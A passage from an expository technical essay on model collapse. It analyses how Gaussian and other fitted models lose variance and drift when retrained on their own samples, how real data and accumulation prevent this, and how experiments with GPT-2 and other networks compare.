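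When data accumulate, the mean is still a martingale and has no tendency to return to μ₀, but it stays close because its steps shrink quickly. The real points retain their influence even as their share of the pool goes to zero, because every later batch is drawn from a Gaussian whose mean depends on them.

Training on all the accumulated data also takes more computation as the pool grows. Kazdan and colleagues therefore test a compromise in which all data accumulate but each model trains on a random subset of fixed size. The error is lower than when new data replace the old, but higher than when each model trains on the whole pool. It usually levels off instead of diverging.

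The Gaussian case shows why the plateau occurs. The mean of a fit to n points from the pool differs from the pool's mean by about σ/√n. In the replacing loop, this error would shift the centre of all later samples. In the subsampling loop, the next subset comes from the whole pool, so most of the error disappears after one generation, and only about 1/k of it passes into the pool through the new points. For n = 100, the fitted mean eventually fluctuates at a root-mean-square distance of about 0.17σ₀ from μ₀, compared with 0.13σ₀ under full accumulation.

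### Fresh real data and the golden ratio

Suppose each generation is fitted to n new points from the original Gaussian and m points from the current fitted one. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* studies this case, partly because privacy law can require a company to delete old user data while new data keep arriving. The new mean is w times the average of the real batch plus (1 − w) times the average of the synthetic batch.

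Write D for the displacement of the mean from μ₀. The real batch centres on μ₀ and the synthetic batch on the current mean, so

Dₖ₊₁ = (1 − w)Dₖ + noise

Each generation removes a fraction w of the mean's displacement from μ₀ and then adds new sampling error. The mean therefore reverts towards μ₀ and is no longer a martingale. With w = 0.01, any displacement takes about 69 generations to halve.

For equal batches (m = n) and a known variance σ², the noise has variance (σ²/n)(w² + (1 − w)²). In the long run the variance V of the displacement no longer changes from one generation to the next, which requires

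V = (1 − w)²V + (σ²/n)(w² + (1 − w)²)

and therefore

V = (σ²/n)(w² + (1 − w)²)/(1 − (1 − w)²)

Setting the derivative of V with respect to w to zero gives w² + w − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. At this weight V is 0.618σ²/n, which is 38% below the error of an estimate from the newest real batch alone. The formula for V also holds when the variance is estimated, because the fitted variance still equals σ² on average.

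The synthetic points help only because they carry information about μ₀ from earlier real batches. At the best weight, the newest real batch supplies 62% of the estimate, the one before it 24% and the one before that 9%.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* gives the best weight for any ratio r of real to synthetic points as (√(r² + 4r) − r)/2. The resulting error is again that weight times σ²/n. Pooling the two batches without distinguishing them gives an error of (r + 1)/(r + 2) times σ²/n.

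| Synthetic points per real point | Best weight on the real batch | Error at the best weight, in units of σ²/n | Error with simple pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.524 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.502 |

When there are equal amounts of real and synthetic data, knowing which points are real barely improves the estimate of the mean. With 100 synthetic points per real one, it reduces the error to less than a fifth. Weighting the points requires a way to recognise synthetic data, such as watermarks, so how much such a tool helps depends on how much synthetic data there is.

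These results assume that the real points are new in each generation. If each generation reuses the original real batch, the mean reverts to that batch's average rather than to μ₀. With equal batches and w = 0.5, the mean's average squared error is then 1.33σ²/n, which is worse than the σ²/n from fitting the real batch once and stopping. With fresh points it is 0.67σ²/n.

### How little real data is enough?

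Under the same scheme, the fitted variance follows

σₖ₊₁² = wŜ + (1 − w)Uσₖ²

where Ŝ is the variance estimate from the real batch and U is the random factor from the original recursion, now for m points. This is the perpetuity form X = AX + B again, with A = (1 − w)U. Repeated multiplication by A shrinks whatever is already there. With w = 0 nothing replaces it and the variance goes to zero. With any positive w, the real batch adds a positive amount in each generation, and the variance keeps fluctuating according to a stable long-run distribution.

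Borkar (2025), in *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, finds the same kind of divide for recursive training in general. Which of two long-run behaviours occurs depends on whether an outside source, however minor, also contributes samples. For the Gaussian, the effect of such a source can be calculated. When w is small and m is large, the long-run variance is distributed as σ₀²θ/γ, where θ = wm and γ is a gamma variable with shape 1 + θ. With 100 real and 100 synthetic points per generation, this gives approximately the following.

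| Weight on the real batch | Median fitted variance | Root-mean-square displacement of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.13σ₀² | 2.2σ₀ |
| 1% | 0.60σ₀² | 0.70σ₀ |
| 10% | 0.94σ₀² | 0.21σ₀ |
| 61.8% | about σ₀² | 0.08σ₀ |

Giving real data a weight w of 0.1% keeps the variance from vanishing, but in a typical generation the variance is only about an eighth of its original value. The effect depends on the product wm, and real data preserve the variance well once w is several times 1/m.

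*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* shows that the average squared error of the variance is infinite exactly when w is at most 1 − √((m − 1)/(m + 1)), which is just under 1% for m = 100. The paper counts this as collapse, but the infinite average again comes from rare extremes. In a single run with w = 0.5%, the variance goes neither to zero nor to infinity. It is below σ₀² most of the time and occasionally rises far above it.

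### Constant or decaying mixing

*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that gradually reducing the share of real data inevitably fails in the long run. It also proves that, in the Gaussian model, a constant share always does better than a decaying one that uses the same total amount of real data.

The formula for V makes both results plausible. For small w and equal batches, V is about σ²/(2wn), which grows without limit as w goes to zero. It also rises more when w falls than it drops when w increases by the same amount. For example, with n = 100, if the weight is 0.02 for a long first phase and 0.005 for an equally long second phase, the mean's average squared displacement is about 0.24σ² in the first and 0.99σ² in the second, or 0.62σ² overall. A constant weight of 0.0125, the average of the two, gives 0.39σ².

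Sampling noise in the synthetic batch makes a declining weight on real data harmful when the batch size stays fixed, but a declining weight can be the right choice when the batches are very large. If they were infinitely large, a weight of 1/k in generation k would be ideal, because the fitted mean would then equal the average of all real points so far and its error would keep falling. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* similarly shows that, with large enough synthetic samples and a weight chosen to suit the planned number of generations T, the average squared error can fall as fast as 1/T, up to a logarithmic factor.

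### Correcting the variance

If the fitted variance tends to shrink, the obvious repair is to multiply it by a constant c > 1 before drawing the next sample. This adds log c to the log-drift rate, the average change in the logarithm of the variance per generation. The typical contraction stops when the two cancel, at

c = exp(−log-drift rate)

For n = 10 the log-drift rate under the unbiased estimator is −0.115, so the critical value is 1.12.

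| Sample size n | Critical c | Equivalent divisor for the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 | 2.07 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 8.02 |
| 100 | 1.010 | 98.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.0001 | 9,998.0 |

Dividing by n − 1 keeps the average variance constant, but the typical variance still shrinks. As the last column shows, dividing by about n − 2 stops this shrinkage and keeps the median roughly constant. No divisor can keep both the average and the median constant, because the variance would have to stop fluctuating.

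The critical value does not stabilise the loop either. The following figures are for n = 10 after 100 generations.

| c | Average variance | Typical variance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ₀² | 0.00001σ₀² | Settles |
| 1.05 | 130σ₀² | 0.0013σ₀² | Settles |
| 1.122 | 100,000σ₀² | σ₀² | Never settles |
| 1.2 | 83 million σ₀² | 820σ₀² | Never settles |

At the critical value, the logarithm of the variance is a random walk without drift. After 100 generations, about a third of runs have a variance below σ₀²/150 or above 150σ₀². Over a long enough run, the variance repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero and repeatedly becomes arbitrarily large, so the mean keeps taking large steps and does not settle. Above the critical value, the variance grows exponentially in almost every run, and the mean's steps grow with it.

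Even a partial correction lets the mean wander farther, because the variance shrinks more slowly. With a large n and a correction half the size of the critical one (for example, c = 1.005 at n = 100), the variance still goes to zero in almost every run, and the mean still settles. But the median distance between the mean's starting and final values rises from 0.82σ₀ to 1.41σ₀. The final value follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that even the average distance is infinite, not just the average squared distance.

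The constant also has to be very accurate. At n = 100, the variance in a typical run halves every 68 generations with c = 1 and doubles about every 72 with c = 1.02. A fixed multiplier stays the same when the variance drifts away from σ₀², so it cannot correct the drift. The real batch in the previous scheme pulls the variance back toward σ₀² in every generation.

### Sampling temperature and sampling bias

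Users of generative models often apply a correction of this kind when they set the temperature, which controls how varied a model's output is. Setting a temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For a Gaussian density, this multiplies the variance by exactly T, so sampling at a temperature of 1.12 would be the critical correction for n = 10. Users more often choose a temperature below 1, because the most typical outputs tend to look better.

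The factor λ ≤ 1 that Alemohammad and colleagues put into their Gaussian loop is such a temperature. It adds log λ to the log-drift rate. At n = 100, setting λ = 0.99 has the same effect as switching from the unbiased estimator to maximum likelihood, and either change makes the typical variance halve every 34 generations. With λ = 0.9, the typical variance halves every 6 generations, and about nine tenths of the contraction comes from λ.

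Larger samples do not help against this bias. Ott notes that Alemohammad and colleagues claim the variance collapses however the sample size grows, and shows that this is wrong for the plain loop. The claim is correct for λ below 1, where the average variance after k generations is λᵏσ₀² at any sample size and goes to zero even if the samples grow without limit.

Accumulation only slows this kind of collapse. If a sampling bias of λ applies to every synthetic batch, generation k multiplies the expected pooled variance by about 1 − (1 − λ)/k, and the product of these factors goes to zero. With λ = 0.9, about half of the variance remains after 1,000 generations and a tenth remains after roughly 15 billion. The proofs that accumulation prevents collapse assume that each batch is a faithful sample from the current fit.

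Fresh real data still provide a floor. With weight w on the real batch, the fitted variance averages

σ₀² w/(1 − (1 − w)λ)

in the long run. For λ = 0.9 and the golden-ratio weight, this is 94% of σ₀². But the floor drops as synthetic data take over. If the weights simply follow the numbers of points, the average variance is 91% of σ₀² with one synthetic point per real point, 50% with ten and 9% with a hundred.

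Alemohammad and colleagues found that when fresh real data arrive in every generation, a modest amount of synthetic data improves an image generator, but too much makes it worse. The unbiased Gaussian loop cannot reproduce this, because adding more synthetic points always makes its estimate of the mean more accurate. The sampling bias may also explain this finding. With λ below 1, the added points also narrow the fitted distribution, and beyond some amount the harm from this narrowing outweighs the gain in accuracy.

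## Does the result hold beyond the one-dimensional Gaussian?

The variance also collapses in many other families of distributions, in several dimensions, and in models of discrete data such as words. How fast it collapses and where a run ends depend on the family. For example, a Gaussian's mean can settle anywhere, while the fitted mean of a Poisson distribution always ends at zero.

### Families that shift and rescale

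A location-scale family consists of all shifted and rescaled copies of one fixed distribution. A draw has the form X = μ + σZ, where Z follows the fixed distribution, μ sets the location and σ sets the scale. Gaussian distributions form one such family, as do uniform distributions on an interval and Laplace distributions, which have an exponential tail on each side.

Suppose the estimators shift and rescale with the data. If every data point x becomes a + bx, with b > 0, the location estimate m becomes a + bm and the scale estimate s becomes bs. The sample mean and standard deviation behave like this, as do the median and the range. Let A and B be the location and scale estimates that the standardised draws Z₁, …, Zₙ would give on their own. One refit is then

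μₖ₊₁ = μₖ + σₖA and σₖ₊₁ = σₖB

The pair (A, B) has the same distribution in every generation and does not depend on the past. The logarithm of σₖ is therefore again a sum of independent terms, and the scale goes to zero in almost every run if the average of log B is negative. The steps of the location then shrink exponentially, so the location converges if log(1 + |A|) has a finite average, which fails only when A has extraordinarily heavy tails. This holds even if A and B depend on each other or the steps favour one direction. Only the Gaussian has an independent sample mean and variance, which makes the calculations easier, but the collapse occurs without it.

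If the variance estimator is unbiased, B² averages 1, so by Jensen's inequality the average of log B is negative unless B is constant. A badly matched estimator can instead make the scale grow. For example, the Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite, and a loop that uses the standard deviation of 100 Cauchy draws as the next scale parameter typically increases the scale more than tenfold in each generation.

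For a symmetric shape with the sample mean and the unbiased variance, the speed depends on the tails through κ, the average fourth power of a draw with mean 0 and variance 1. One refit changes the variance by a random fraction whose own variance is about (κ − 1)/n, and the log-drift rate is about minus half of that. The argument that gave the Gaussian's final displacement then gives a Student t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom again, stretched by √(2/(κ − 1)). For large n:

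| Shape | κ | Log-drift rate of the variance | Half-life of the variance | Median final displacement of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8 | −0.4/n | 1.7n | 1.29σ₀ |
| Gaussian | 3 | −1/n | 0.69n | 0.82σ₀ |
| Laplace | 6 | −2.5/n | 0.28n | 0.52σ₀ |

Heavier tails make the variance estimate noisier, so the variance collapses sooner and the mean has less time to wander.

The choice of estimator can matter more than the shape of the distribution. Xu and colleagues give the example of a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to θ. The maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is the largest draw, which falls short of θ by more than δ with probability (1 − δ/θ)ⁿ. The logarithm of the ratio of the largest draw to θ averages exactly −1/n, so with n = 100 the estimate in a typical run halves every 69 generations. Multiplying the estimate by (n + 1)/n removes its bias and lengthens the half-life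 to about 14,000 generations. Twice the sample mean is also unbiased but much noisier, and its half-life is only about 416 generations.

For the Gaussian, removing the bias only doubled the half-life, because bias and random fluctuation contributed equally to the contraction. For the uniform distribution, almost all of the contraction comes from bias, because the largest of n draws fluctuates by only about 1/n of its value.

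### Several dimensions

In d dimensions, the loop fits a mean vector and a covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances along the coordinate axes, and the other entries measure how the coordinates vary together. Ott writes one refit with the unbiased estimator as

Σₖ₊₁ = Σₖ^(1/2) W Σₖ^(1/2)/(n − 1)

where Σₖ^(1/2) is the matrix square root and W is a Wishart matrix, the d-dimensional counterpart of the chi-squared variable Q. Matrices do not commute, so taking logarithms no longer turns the product into a simple sum.

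Ott therefore follows the trace, the sum of the variances along the axes. Along the principal axes of the current Gaussian, one refit multiplies each variance by an independent chi-squared variable divided by n − 1. Ott splits the change in the trace into two factors. The first is the sum of these d chi-squared variables divided by its average. It has the same form as U in one dimension, but with d(n − 1) degrees of freedom, so its product over the generations goes to zero. The second depends on how that sum divides among the axes. It averages 1, so its running product is a nonnegative martingale and converges to a finite value. The trace is its starting value times these two products, so it goes to zero in almost every run.

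A shorter argument works when the sample size is constant. Projecting a Gaussian sample onto a fixed line gives a one-dimensional Gaussian sample, so the variance along that line follows the one-dimensional recursion exactly. Each of the d variances in the trace therefore goes to zero. This argument also gives a faster rate than Ott's proof, which bounds the trace by C exp(−k/(2d(n − 1))), a bound that weakens as d grows. Along any fixed line, the typical variance falls like exp(−k/n) regardless of d. Each coordinate of the mean converges as in one dimension.

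The shape of the fitted Gaussian changes too. Its contours are ellipsoids, and the eigenvalues of Σ are the variances along their principal axes. We calculate here how fast each eigenvalue shrinks when n > d. The Bartlett decomposition writes W as TTᵀ, where T is a lower-triangular matrix with independent entries. The square of its i-th diagonal entry is a chi-squared variable with n − i degrees of freedom. Write Σₖ = LₖLₖᵀ with Lₖ also lower-triangular. Rotating a Wishart matrix leaves its distribution unchanged, so one refit amounts to

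Lₖ₊₁ = LₖT/√(n − 1)

When triangular matrices multiply, so do their diagonal entries. The logarithm of the squared i-th diagonal entry of L therefore changes by an average of

ψ((n − i)/2) − log((n − 1)/2) ≈ −i/n

per generation, and for products of independent triangular matrices these averages are also the long-run rates of the eigenvalues. For i = 1 this is the one-dimensional log-drift rate.

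| Eigenvalue | Long-run rate, n = 10 | Long-run rate, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | −0.115 | −0.0101 |
| Second | −0.248 | −0.0204 |
| Third | −0.401 | −0.0308 |

Such rates are called Lyapunov exponents. *Matsumoto-Yor and Dufresne type theorems for a random walk* (2021) also calculates them for Wishart steps, using triangular matrices. *Lyapunov exponents for products of complex Gaussian random matrices* (2012) notes an earlier exact result for matrices with independent real Gaussian entries, which also involves the digamma function.

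The second eigenvalue shrinks about twice as fast as the largest, so the fitted Gaussian narrows to a line before it vanishes. At these rates, with n = 100, the second axis is about 0.6% as wide as the first after 1,000 generations, although individual runs vary widely. The line's direction is random if the original Gaussian was round, and it settles because a refit can hardly turn a very thin ellipse. A direction chosen in advance is almost never exactly perpendicular to this line, so the variance along that direction shrinks only as fast as the largest eigenvalue.

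When there are fewer points than dimensions, much of the collapse happens in the first refit, because n points span at most n − 1 dimensions. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 numbers, so a Gaussian fitted to 1,000 such images has zero variance in all but 999 directions.

### Coins, counts and mixtures

A Bernoulli variable is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The maximum-likelihood estimate of p is the share of ones in the sample, so the number of ones in the next sample, npₖ₊₁, is binomial with n trials and probability pₖ. If a sample contains no ones, the fitted p is 0 and every later sample consists of zeros. Both 0 and 1 are absorbing states, meaning the loop cannot leave them. From any other value, there is a positive chance of reaching one of them in the next generation, so with probability 1 the loop is absorbed after finitely many generations, whereas a Gaussian's variance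 approaches zero without reaching it.

The fitted p is a martingale, so its average stays at p₀. Since it ends at 0 or 1, it must end at 1 with probability p₀ and at 0 with probability 1 − p₀, as Suresh and colleagues also find. As in the Gaussian loop under maximum likelihood, the spreads within and between runs have a constant sum, because a draw from a randomly chosen run is always 1 with probability p₀:

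E[pₖ(1 − pₖ)] + Var(pₖ) = p₀(1 − p₀)

where E is the average over runs. The first term shrinks by the same factor as in the Gaussian loop, 1 − 1/n per generation.

*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves absorption for any number of categories and shows how to find the expected time it takes. Let the matrix Q contain the probabilities of moving between non-absorbing states. The expected times t then solve the linear system (I − Q)t = 1, with I the identity matrix and 1 a column of ones. With two tosses, the only non-absorbing state is one head and one tail. It repeats with probability ½, so the expected time is two generations. For large n, the system turns into a differential equation with the solution

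−2n(p₀ log p₀ + (1 − p₀) log(1 − p₀))

With n = 100 this is about 139 generations from p₀ = 0.5 and about 100 from p₀ = 0.2.

In a text, each word has its own Bernoulli loop, in which p is the word's frequency. Suresh and colleagues ask how long a word survives. If it occurs λ times in the original corpus, they prove that it is still present after k generations with probability at least

1 − exp(−λgₖ)

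where gₖ lies between 1/k and 3/k. For a rare word in a large corpus, the bound is nearly exact. Each occurrence then leaves a Poisson number of occurrences in the next corpus, with mean 1, and 1 − exp(−gₖ) is the chance that the line of copies from one occurrence survives k generations. For large k, gₖ is close to 2/k. A word that occurs ten times has about a 60% chance of surviving 20 generations and an 18% chance of surviving 100.

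Words therefore disappear much more gradually than the Gaussian's variance shrinks, since the variance's typical value falls exponentially. The average count stays at λ, so the words that survive must become more common. Suresh and colleagues tested the bounds on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, with a million generated words per generation. Their theory treats words as independent draws, but they report that the bounds were also close for n-gram models, which choose each word based on the few before it.

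A Poisson distribution describes counts, such as the number of calls in an hour, and has a single parameter λ that is both its mean and its variance. The fitted λ is a martingale, but it can't settle at a positive value, because the variance would still be positive and the next sample would move it again. The mean and variance therefore reach zero together. Suresh and colleagues derive the exact probability that λ is still positive after k generations, 1 − exp(−nλ₀gₖ), where n is the number of samples per generation, g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ). With n = 100 and λ₀ = 1, half of all runs reach zero in just under 290 generations. For large k the probability falls like 2nλ₀/k, so slowly that the average time to reach zero is infinite.

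For the equal mixture of Gaussians centred at μ and −μ, reflecting the negative draws to the positive side turns the two peaks into roughly one, and the problem then resembles the single Gaussian. With their approximate maximum-likelihood estimator and n ≥ 3, Suresh and colleagues prove

Pr(σₖ > ε) ≤ (σ₀/ε) exp(−k/(4n))

This is almost the Gaussian bound. The fitted distribution ends as two points a random distance apart, each with probability ½. Both peaks survive only because the model fixes their weights. If the loop also estimated the weights, the share of draws in one peak would follow the Bernoulli loop once the peaks were well separated, and one peak would eventually disappear.

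### Exponential families and absorbing states

The theorem of Jangjoo and colleagues covers a much larger class of models, the exponential families with bounded sufficient statistics. Under maximum likelihood, the sample averages of these statistics are bounded martingales, so they must converge. But each generation draws a new sample, so the averages keep fluctuating as long as the statistics vary from draw to draw. They can therefore converge only to an absorbing state in which every draw gives the same values of the statistics.

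An absorbing state can still allow varied output. Jangjoo and colleagues give the example of the Ising model, a physics model of N spins that each equal +1 or −1. One parameter controls the average spin, and a second controls how strongly the spins tend to agree. A run can end with the total spin frozen at any of N + 1 values, after which the model produces all arrangements with that total equally often. With 20 spins and a total of zero, there are 184,756 such arrangements. Without the second parameter, the spins are independent. In simulations of this case, the time until they all agree is roughly proportional to the number of spins times the sample size, as expected of a Bernoulli loop with that many tosses per generation.

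Jangjoo and colleagues also find that the expected entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, falls at a rate proportional to the number of parameters D. Their formula gives a loss of D/n per generation, but the correct value is D/(2n), because the second-order term in their expansion has a factor of ½. This agrees with the one-dimensional Gaussian, which has two parameters. Its entropy is ½ log σ² plus a constant, and falls by about 1/n per generation under maximum likelihood. A d-dimensional Gaussian has d(d + 3)/2 parameters, so its entropy loss grows roughly with the square of the dimension. For discrete data the formula holds only until values begin to disappear, since entropy cannot fall below zero.

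Two changes can prevent absorption. One is to add m data points from an outside source q in each generation. The other is to multiply the likelihood by a prior, a distribution that favours some parameter values in advance. For large n, Jangjoo and colleagues find that the parameters θ then have a long-run density proportional to

p₀(θ)² exp(−2m D(q‖θ))

where p₀(θ) is the prior and D(q‖θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the source from the fitted model. Without a prior, the first factor is 1. The result holds only if the expression has a finite integral. In their simulations of the Ising model, a single outside point per generation was enough, and the parameters followed the predicted distribution over ten million generations.

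Adding one extra point to each generation's sample of size n shifts the estimate toward the source by an amount of order 1/n. This shift is negligible in a single fit to a very large sample, but it accumulates over repeated fits because it is always in the same direction. Sampling errors are larger, of order 1/√n, but they partly cancel. After n generations, the total shift and the total random movement are both of order 1.

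Jangjoo and colleagues show that an exponential prior alone does not prevent collapse in the Poisson model. The prior favours small values of λ, which pulls the fit toward the absorbing state. With outside data from a Poisson distribution with mean λ₀, the fitted mean follows a gamma distribution with shape 2mλ₀ instead of collapsing.

Outside data make each loss temporary, but they may not keep the fitted model close to the source. For a Bernoulli model with m outside tosses per generation and no prior, the formula gives p a long-run beta distribution with parameters 2mp₀ and 2m(1 − p₀). If p₀ = 0.5 and m = 1, this distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. If p₀ = 0.1 with the same m, the fitted p spends nearly half its time below 0.01.

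### Genetic drift

The Bernoulli loop is also one of the oldest models in population genetics, the Wright–Fisher model. Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright developed it around 1930, and Wright's 1931 paper *Evolution in Mendelian Populations* is a standard reference. The model describes a population of N individuals, each carrying one of two variants of a gene. In every generation, N offspring replace all the parents, and each offspring copies the variant of a randomly chosen parent. If i parents carry the first variant, the number of offspring that carry it is binomial with N draws and probability i/N, which is exactly the Bernoulli refit with individuals in place of data points.

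Geneticists call the resulting random change in frequencies genetic drift. If many isolated populations start with the same mixture of variants, each one loses variation until a single variant remains. Different populations keep different variants, so variation within each population turns into differences between populations.

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) models a text corpus in which M newly generated words replace a fraction α of the corpus in each generation. A word with frequency p keeps that frequency on average, and the variance of the change is α²p(1 − p)/M. From this we can calculate both halves of the classical result. In each generation, the expected value of p(1 − p) within a line is multiplied by 1 − α²/M, and the variance of p between lines grows by the amount lost. Full replacement (α = 1) is the Wright–Fisher model. Replacing half the corpus, with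 M unchanged, cuts the rate of loss to a quarter.

In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) compare words in a language model's training data to gene variants in a population. A word that drops out of the corpus cannot return, just as a lost variant cannot return without mutation. They consider the comparison less direct for images, because a model can still produce a combination of pixels that was missing from its training data. For images, they point to continuous versions of the Wright–Fisher model, such as the one Motoo Kimura solved in 1955.

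The analogy is exact when the fit copies the observed frequencies of independent draws. Neural networks do not do this precisely, and neither does the Gaussian fit, which discards the data points and keeps only an estimated mean and variance.

Drift theory predicts the Gaussian loop's average spreads exactly, but not the behaviour of individual runs. Suppose n points are drawn once from the original Gaussian, and each generation then resamples n points from the previous generation with replacement. This is the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift with n variants. The expected variance within a run falls by the factor 1 − 1/n per generation, exactly as in the Gaussian loop under maximum likelihood, and the variance between runs again rises to σ₀². But after about 2n generations on average, all points are copies of one original draw, and the variance within the run is exactly zero. The final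 position is therefore a random draw from the original Gaussian, whereas the refitted Gaussian's mean follows the heavier-tailed t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom.

The agreement in averages extends to outside data, which correspond to immigration. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, measures diversity by the probability that two draws differ. When each generation pools m real samples with n generated ones, diversity settles at the following fraction of its value in the real data:

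m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m²)

When a Gaussian is fitted by maximum likelihood to the same kind of pool, balancing the second moments shows that the expected fitted variance is exactly this fraction of σ₀². When m is much smaller than n, the fraction is close to 2m/(2m + 1), which doesn't depend on n. One real sample per generation then preserves about two thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve about 95%.

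These averages again differ from what happens in a typical run. With one real point per generation and a large n, the Gaussian's median variance is only about 0.46σ₀², although its average is 0.67σ₀². Rare words are also much harder to protect than overall diversity. Gilestro points out that a word of frequency p appears among m real samples with a probability of only about 1 − exp(−mp). For a word with a frequency of one in ten thousand to appear among the real samples in most generations, each generation needs on the order of ten thousand real samples.

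Genetics also has models of loops with a preferred direction. Yoon and colleagues model a trait such as height, whose variance has an inherited part and an environmental part σ_E². Selection removes fixed shares of the lowest and highest values in each generation, and the environment then adds σ_E² again. Unless the two shares are equal, the mean moves by a constant amount per generation in the long run, while the variance levels off above zero. If selection always keeps the upper half, for example, the variance settles at about 1.57σ_E² and the mean rises by about 0.36σ_E per generation. The model has no sampling error, so larger samples would not slow the movement of the mean.

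## Do trained generative models contract and wander in the same way?

Neural networks that train repeatedly on their own output lose variety, often within ten generations. It is much less clear whether they also wander at random, because most experiments compare each run only with its own starting point, while random wandering shows up in how far several runs move apart.

### An experiment that could separate the two movements

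To test the Gaussian model, one would start several runs from the same network, with the same data scheme and sample size but different random draws. In every generation, a separate, fixed network would convert each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts or images. The within-run spread is the variance of a run's embeddings around their mean, and the between-run spread is the variance of these means across runs.

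Let mₖ be the centre of a run at generation k, and m₀ the common starting centre. Averaged over runs,

average of |mₖ − m₀|² = |average of mₖ − m₀|² + between-run spread

The first term on the right measures systematic displacement, which all runs share. In the Gaussian loop this term is zero at every generation because the fitted mean is a martingale, so all the displacement comes from the second term.

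A single run gives one value of |mₖ − m₀|², which isn't enough to separate a systematic push from random wandering. If one run has moved by one unit, a second run might end in the same place, which would suggest a push, or one unit from the start in another direction, which would suggest wandering. Even steady movement in one direction over many generations doesn't distinguish the two. A phrase that happens to be common in the first batch can become more common each time the model trains on it, while another run amplifies a different phrase.

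A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of how much the centres vary between runs. If the centres scatter like a Gaussian, the standard error of their estimated variance in any one direction is about 71% of the true variance with five runs and 29% with 25. It also helps to include a control that trains repeatedly on human data, because otherwise one can't tell the effect of synthetic data from the effect of training many times. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) includes such a control in its study of social bias in generated biographies.

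### The early experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested variational autoencoders, which compress images into short codes and generate new images from random codes. Over nine generations, the codes that the original network assigned to the generated images lost their tails and concentrated around an average image, a contraction like the one in the Gaussian loop.

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on output from earlier generations of the model. (Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.) Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with church architecture, while generation 9 produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The repetition suggests contraction and the change of subject suggests movement, but we can't tell from one text whether another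 run would also have ended with jackrabbits. They found only early signs of collapse in fine-tuned language models.

Models trained from scratch can contract further. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with logical expressions, in which correctness improved at first while lexical diversity fell nearly to zero within 50 generations.

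Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of instructions and responses. When about 12,500 new synthetic examples replaced the old data in each generation, the test loss on real data kept rising. When the new examples were added to the old data instead, the loss stayed bounded. This agrees with the Gaussian results for replacing and accumulating data, but test loss can't distinguish contraction from wandering, because it rises with both, as D(P₀‖Pₖ) does.

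According to its abstract, *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* validates its theory with experiments on variational autoencoders, diffusion models (which turn noise into images step by step) and GPT-2. Confirming the predicted equal split between drift and contraction requires measuring each separately, because the total rate of loss could match the theory even if the split did not.

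### Entropy falls before the loss rises

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) followed five runs of a language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhang measured the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of examples and the model's perplexity on validation text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Entropy fell below half its starting value at a median of generation 4. Perplexity rose above five times its lowest value and stayed there from a median of generation 6. Entropy crossed its threshold first in all five runs.

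Zhang also trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on Wikipedia text. In one version, the open loop, nothing limits how much the model relies on its own output. A second version mixes in 10% real data.

| Generation | Entropy, open loop | Perplexity, open loop | Entropy, 10% real | Perplexity, 10% real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
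| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

By generation 3 of the open loop, entropy had fallen by 39%, but perplexity was still better than at the start. How long before collapse the entropy signal appears depends on the thresholds. By Zhang's criteria, the signal in GPT-2 comes at generation 4 and visible collapse at generation 7, although perplexity had already doubled from its lowest value by generation 4.

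The Gaussian loop has a similar quiet phase. Suppose the mean stays at μ₀ and the variance falls to a fraction s of its original value. The entropy then changes by ½ log s, while the loss on original data rises by

½(1/s − 1 + log s)

For s near 1, this is about (1 − s)²/4. A small contraction therefore lowers the entropy in proportion to its size but raises the loss only in proportion to its square. When the variance has fallen by 20%, the entropy has fallen by 0.11, but perplexity has risen by only 1.4%. When half the variance is left, perplexity is up by 17%, and when a tenth is left, it is 28 times its starting value.

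This explains why a test score can hide contraction, but not why GPT-2's perplexity improved by a quarter at first. Unlike the Gaussian loop, GPT-2 does not start from a perfect model of the data. If the first model spreads its probability too widely, some narrowing brings it closer to real text before further narrowing makes it worse.

Zhang also measured how much the model's average internal representation of the fixed examples changed between consecutive generations. These steps became shorter as the entropy fell, like the mean's steps in the Gaussian loop. But steps can also shrink when a systematic push moves the model towards a fixed endpoint, so the shorter steps don't show that the movement was random.

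### Networks that smooth and networks that sharpen

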